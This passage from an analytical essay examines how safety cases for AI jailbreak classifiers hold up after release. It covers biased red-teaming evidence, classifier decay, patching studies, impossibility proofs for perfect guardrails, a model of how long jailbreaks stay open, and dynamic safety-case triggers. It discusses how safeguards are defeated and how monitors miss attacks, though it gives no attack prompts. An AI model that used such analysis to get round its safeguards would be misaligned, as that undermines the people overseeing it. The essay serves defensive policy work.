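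There is no evidence that developers have hidden failures on this scale, and some have published embarrassing ones. OpenAI reported AISI's universal jailbreaks of its own models, and Anthropic reported the four techniques that defeated its older classifiers. But outsiders can't check how complete the record is. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Government testing does little to solve this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

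Evidence from independent jailbreakers is biased toward successful attacks, because people who defeat a famous model often post about it and those who give up after a week usually don't. Readers may therefore think the classifiers are useless if they rely only on social media, or nearly unbreakable if they rely only on company reports.

Independent public tests help because the testers decide what to publish. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has full control over the findings, unlike in its private work for AI companies. The benchmarking group MLCommons tested 39 models for its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* and found that none was as safe under jailbreak attack as in normal use. However, it removed the names of the commercial systems, so readers can't use the results to check any one company's safety case.

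The clearing house's statistics would be a large improvement, but they would not show how much effort went into finding the jailbreaks. Ten reports about one model and two about another might only mean that more people had attacked the first. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. AI developers could do the same by announcing each red-teaming campaign in advance and later publishing the hours spent, the testers' level of access and the number of jailbreaks at each grade, whatever the result.

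## Keeping a safety case valid as classifiers decay and are patched

Even a complete public record of red-teaming would describe each classifier only as it was when the testers attacked it. A release lasts for months, during which the attackers, the model, the product and the classifier can all change.

### Why protection weakens after approval

As Clymer and colleagues point out, a much larger pool of people can look for jailbreaks after release, and any of them may post one. The effort a novice needs to get past the classifier may then fall from hundreds of hours to a few minutes, even though the classifier has not changed since approval.

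The model behind the classifier can also improve. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in a hundred, and the developer puts the same classifier around a better model. The miss rate may not change, but an attacker now gets more help from each miss. A miss rate that was acceptable for the old model may be too high for the new one.

Products also gain tools, so a classifier tested on chat messages may have to judge web pages, files and program code a year later. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate a computer for their user, warns that interfaces and extensions keep changing after release, so adequate controls can "silently become stale".

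Developers loosen classifiers too, often for good reasons, as Anthropic did in August with Fable 5's biology classifier. Red-teaming results for the stricter version then no longer apply. Smaller changes of this kind are easy to overlook because no single one seems big enough to need a new safety case.

### What a patch repairs

When a classifier fails, the developer usually patches it, and patches seem to work well on attacks that resemble earlier ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, and retrained an input classifier on them. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on average for new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6% for variants that the classifier had not been trained on. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

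The second reduction leaves 6.4% of the original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% left by the first. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, so no variant was a response to the new classifier.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the patching of a small commercial guardrail model. The model comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company whose staff co-wrote the paper. Between April and June 2026, 15 new kinds of threat needed an update, and a largely automated process dealt with 14 of them. The six updates described in detail each took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. These times are measured from when staff began to confirm a threat, so they exclude any time it went unnoticed. The product mostly handles single requests on subjects such as gambling, so the times may not carry over to weapons classifiers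 that face long conversations.

Under Sangfor's process, an update ships only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score reflects both missed threats and false alarms. The rule is sensible, but it compares each version only with the one before, so performance on an old threat could drop four points at every update without violating the rule. That did not happen in the six updates, though the score on one general benchmark fell from 77.8 to 73.8 after the fourth and then mostly recovered. Also comparing each version with the one originally approved would catch a gradual decline.

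A patch can also make a classifier block harmless requests. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025), written by guardrail developers, calls updating detectors after release one of the largest challenges in their work, because an unexpected rise in false alarms can disrupt customers' systems. The developers run several versions side by side to check for such problems.

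Evidence from ordinary software is more discouraging. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI system attacked repairs that had already blocked the original exploit, and in 41 of 101 runs it found another way to exploit the same flaw. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, although these rounds came from continuing contests and so aren't independent trials. In one of them the attacker read the patch first, which outsiders can't normally do with a classifier on a developer's servers. These figures aren't failure rates for classifiers, but they suggest that stopping the original attack is a weak test of a repair. The 99% success rate of Fable 5's retrained classifier comes from this kind of test.

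### What the impossibility proof rules out

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that a developer could never finish patching. He concludes that every finite set of guardrails will be defeated by at least one prompt.

The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. He first shows that a policy should block infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt without changing what it asks for. He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely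 many harmful prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for a large n. A short program could then search all prompts and proofs until it found a pair the checker accepted, and print the prompt. That program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So there are truths about harmful prompts that the checker can never verify.

These truths are about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev infers that some prompt gets through because the checker can't prove them, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The theorem would also apply to a classifier that blocked every prompt, and that classifier would let nothing through.

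*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), considers a model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a perfect guard, one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For certain idealised policies about what an output would cause, no such algorithm exists, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for guardrails on the programs that AI agents run.

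This result doesn't rule out a perfect guard for a model whose outputs have a maximum length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so the guard could in principle be an enormous list of right answers. The same applies to prompts that must fit into a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Vassilev offers a second theorem for such systems, but it also concerns the length of programs, so it doesn't rule out a list. Nobody could write the list in practice, and Vassilev notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits.

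So no developer can credibly promise that a useful model has no jailbreaks. This barely weakens a safety case, since Anthropic and OpenAI already concede the point. The proofs don't show how hard it is to find a prompt that works. It might take ten minutes, or longer than anyone would spend. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for a guard's average error and doesn't determine the likelihood or cost of a successful attack. Vassilev's proof also doesn't give attackers a method for finding a jailbreak.

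A low average error isn't enough to reassure us, though. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss from one use of a model: the chance that the user is an attacker, times the chance that the attacker succeeds, times the damage. If one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and does $10 million of damage with each success, the expected loss is at least 10 cents per use, or $100 million over a billion uses. The bound holds however rarely the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary traffic. The attacker's success rate therefore matters more than the average error, and only testing can estimate it.

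Testing is better at disproving safety than at proving it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) formalizes this for a simplified system, where anyone can check a reported breach by running it, but certifying the system requires showing that the risk is low enough for every possible prompt.

### How often a jailbreak is open

Since new jailbreaks will keep appearing, a safety case depends on how long each one works. Suppose attackers find usable jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of r a year, and each works for a time t before a patch stops it. A jailbreak is open now if someone found it within the last t. The average number open is therefore rt, and the chance that none is open is e^(−rt). The share of time with at least one open is:

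share = 1 − e^(−rt)

If six jailbreaks a year last 14 days each, rt is 6 × 14/365, or 0.23, and the share is about 21%, or 75 days a year. If each lasts two days, the share falls to about 3%, or 12 days.

We can put these shares into the earlier worked example, in which the safeguards lengthened a novice's project from 20 weeks to 40 and the limit on uplift was 50 deaths a year. We assume the worst case for publicity, in which every novice hears of a jailbreak at once and works at the unrestricted speed until the developer patches it. If a jailbreak is available for a share s of the time, the project takes about 40/(1 + s) weeks.

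| Jailbreaks a year | Average days open | Share of time open | Weeks to finish | Uplift (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 3% | 39 | 34 |
| 6 | 14 | 21% | 33 | 54 |
| 6 | 28 | 37% | 29 | 74 |
| 12 | 14 | 37% | 29 | 74 |

The developer stays within its limit on harm if it patches jailbreaks in two days, but not if it takes 14. The longest it can take is about 11 days, or under six if attackers find jailbreaks twice as often. A developer can therefore calculate its maximum time to patch from its limit on harm.

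The fourth row of the table also shows what happens if half of all patches, including patches for variants, miss a close variant that works for another 14 days. The average jailbreak then lasts 28 days instead of 14. A patch that arrives on time but misses variants can weaken the safety case as much as one that arrives two weeks late.

Fast patching protects much less against an attacker who needs a jailbreak only once. At six a year, a new jailbreak appears about every two months, however quickly the developer patches each one. An attacker who can wait and needs only an hour with the model will eventually succeed. Peng and colleagues accept that relying solely on rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

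### Jailbreaks nobody reports

A developer knows t only for the jailbreaks it finds. The formula still works when jailbreaks last for different lengths of time, with t as the average, but a single unnoticed jailbreak can account for most of that average. Suppose five of the year's six jailbreaks last two days each and the sixth goes unnoticed for 180. The share of time with at least one jailbreak open is then about 41%. Patching the other five in one day instead of two lowers it only to 40%.

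That 41% overstates the danger to the public, because few people probably know about a jailbreak that stays unnoticed for six months. But a developer with excellent patching figures could still be exposed for much of the year without knowing it, and only better detection would help.

A developer can estimate how many jailbreaks it misses by having outsiders secretly use working ones on the live system and counting how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch six out of ten, there may be about ten real jailbreaks for every six the developer finds. This assumes that real attackers are as easy to notice as the outsiders, but real attackers may well be more careful.

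Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can also search its records for the first use, but only as far back as it keeps the data. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, so a jailbreak that someone had used for six months could look only a month old.

### Is a promise to patch evidence of safety?

A critic could object to this whole approach because a safety case is supposed to show that a system is acceptably safe to use, while a promise to patch describes what the developer intends to do later. People can misuse the model until a jailbreak is patched. Worse, a developer with weak classifiers can always promise to patch them quickly.

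The usual reply is that other fields accept vulnerabilities and manage them. Software companies sell programs that almost certainly contain unknown flaws, and fix them as people find them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how aviation relies on tracking hazards and measuring safety while aircraft are in service. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* recommends much the same for AI, with constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says the aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

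This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary cybercrime, where victims can often recover and defenders can repair their own systems. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because no patch would undo the harm of an epidemic, and its victims would not have consented to the risk in the way a company chooses to run flawed software.

A record of fast repairs is evidence of what the developer can already do, though the critic is right that a bare promise proves nothing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise responding to new attacks before release. Suppose outsiders ran 20 surprise drills, each with a new jailbreak, and the developer noticed and fixed every one within two days. By the same reasoning as the 3/H bound, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of similar incidents would take longer. That would be good support for a safety case about harms that require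 long projects, but little support for one about harms that take an afternoon.

### What a case for a changing safeguard needs

A dynamic safety case is one that engineers keep updating during a system's life. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the term to Denney, Pai and Habli. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) explains that a conventional case suits the period before release but may become incorrect or obsolete once the system is running. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems, requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a safety claim may no longer be true. But the founding research did not explain how to respond when an indicator shows a problem. For frontier AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) left the use of such indicators to future work.

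One way to choose indicators is to ask what would prove each claim wrong. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach that links each possible challenge to the claim it questions. A case for a runtime classifier might look like this, with invented triggers:

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion takes too much effort | Hours skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak | Under 100 hours | Block more until a retest passes |
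| The developer notices failures | Share of planted jailbreaks that its monitors catch | Under 80% | Switch off the riskiest tools |
| Repairs come in time | Days from first use to a working patch | Over 11 days | Offer the model only to vetted users |
| The tested system is the one in use | Changes to the model, tools or thresholds | Any change outside what testers covered | Retest before the change goes live |

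The case should also have an expiry date, after which the developer must stop offering the model unless someone renews the approval. Otherwise, an old case stays in force just because nobody has reviewed it. The first period should be short because early evidence is thin. By the 3/H rule, three months without a known jailbreak is still consistent with a rate of 12 a year. Test results also go out of date quickly once the public starts trying to break the system. Volunteers in Anthropic's 2025 challenge spent more than twice as many hours in one week as its testers later spent on the final system of *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

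The limit on time to patch needs a defined starting point. Clymer and colleagues call their one-month limit arbitrary, and they describe its start in two ways. In their summary, the month begins when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold, but in the full argument it begins when the developer identifies risk above the threshold. The earlier start is clearly better, because the later one would allow the risk to stay too high for a month without the developer breaking its commitment.

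An independent tester should test the system again after each patch. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the configuration the developer will deploy, including its memory and tool policies. AISI could not do this for OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5. A good retest would measure how long skilled people who know the original jailbreak take to find a variant. It would also repeat older jailbreaks and count false refusals.

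Such a test can take weeks, while Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer patches every 24 hours, so holding each patch for outside approval would leave known holes open. It makes more sense to ship each patch once it passes automated tests, and to have outsiders test the accumulated changes every month and after any major repair. Until they have done so, the developer should treat the safety case's estimate of attackers' effort as unconfirmed. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, says she wants every change to a model or its prompts to automatically trigger a fixed series of attacks. That would provide the automated tests, but a fixed series can't replace people who adapt their attacks.

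The developer should agree on the triggers for restriction or withdrawal before release, when it doesn't yet know whether they will work against it. After release, it could lose customers by restricting the model, so it has an incentive to judge a new jailbreak minor. The suspension of Fable 5 shows what can happen without agreed triggers. Limiting the model to vetted users or switching off some tools may be enough, without full withdrawal.

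A developer can avoid setting off strict triggers by not looking for jailbreaks. The case therefore also needs a minimum amount of testing, for example 500 hours of outside red-teaming each quarter, and it should lapse if the developer falls short.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice offers one way to meet them. In the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Developers also file a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must complete a new assessment of the most serious risks before updating the report.

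The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers need not follow the code if they can show in some other way that they comply with the rules. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the overview, the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. A European developer may therefore have to withdraw a model even if none of its own triggers has been met.

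METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn such rules into company policy, with sections on monitoring after release and on updating model reports. It draws mainly on the EU code but also on other sources, including SB-53, California's transparency law for frontier AI. For a company that retrains its classifiers every few weeks, the hard part is deciding which changes are big enough to reopen the assessment. The company could settle much of this in advance by listing in the safety case the range of models, tools and thresholds that its testers covered, and treating anything outside that range as a new release.
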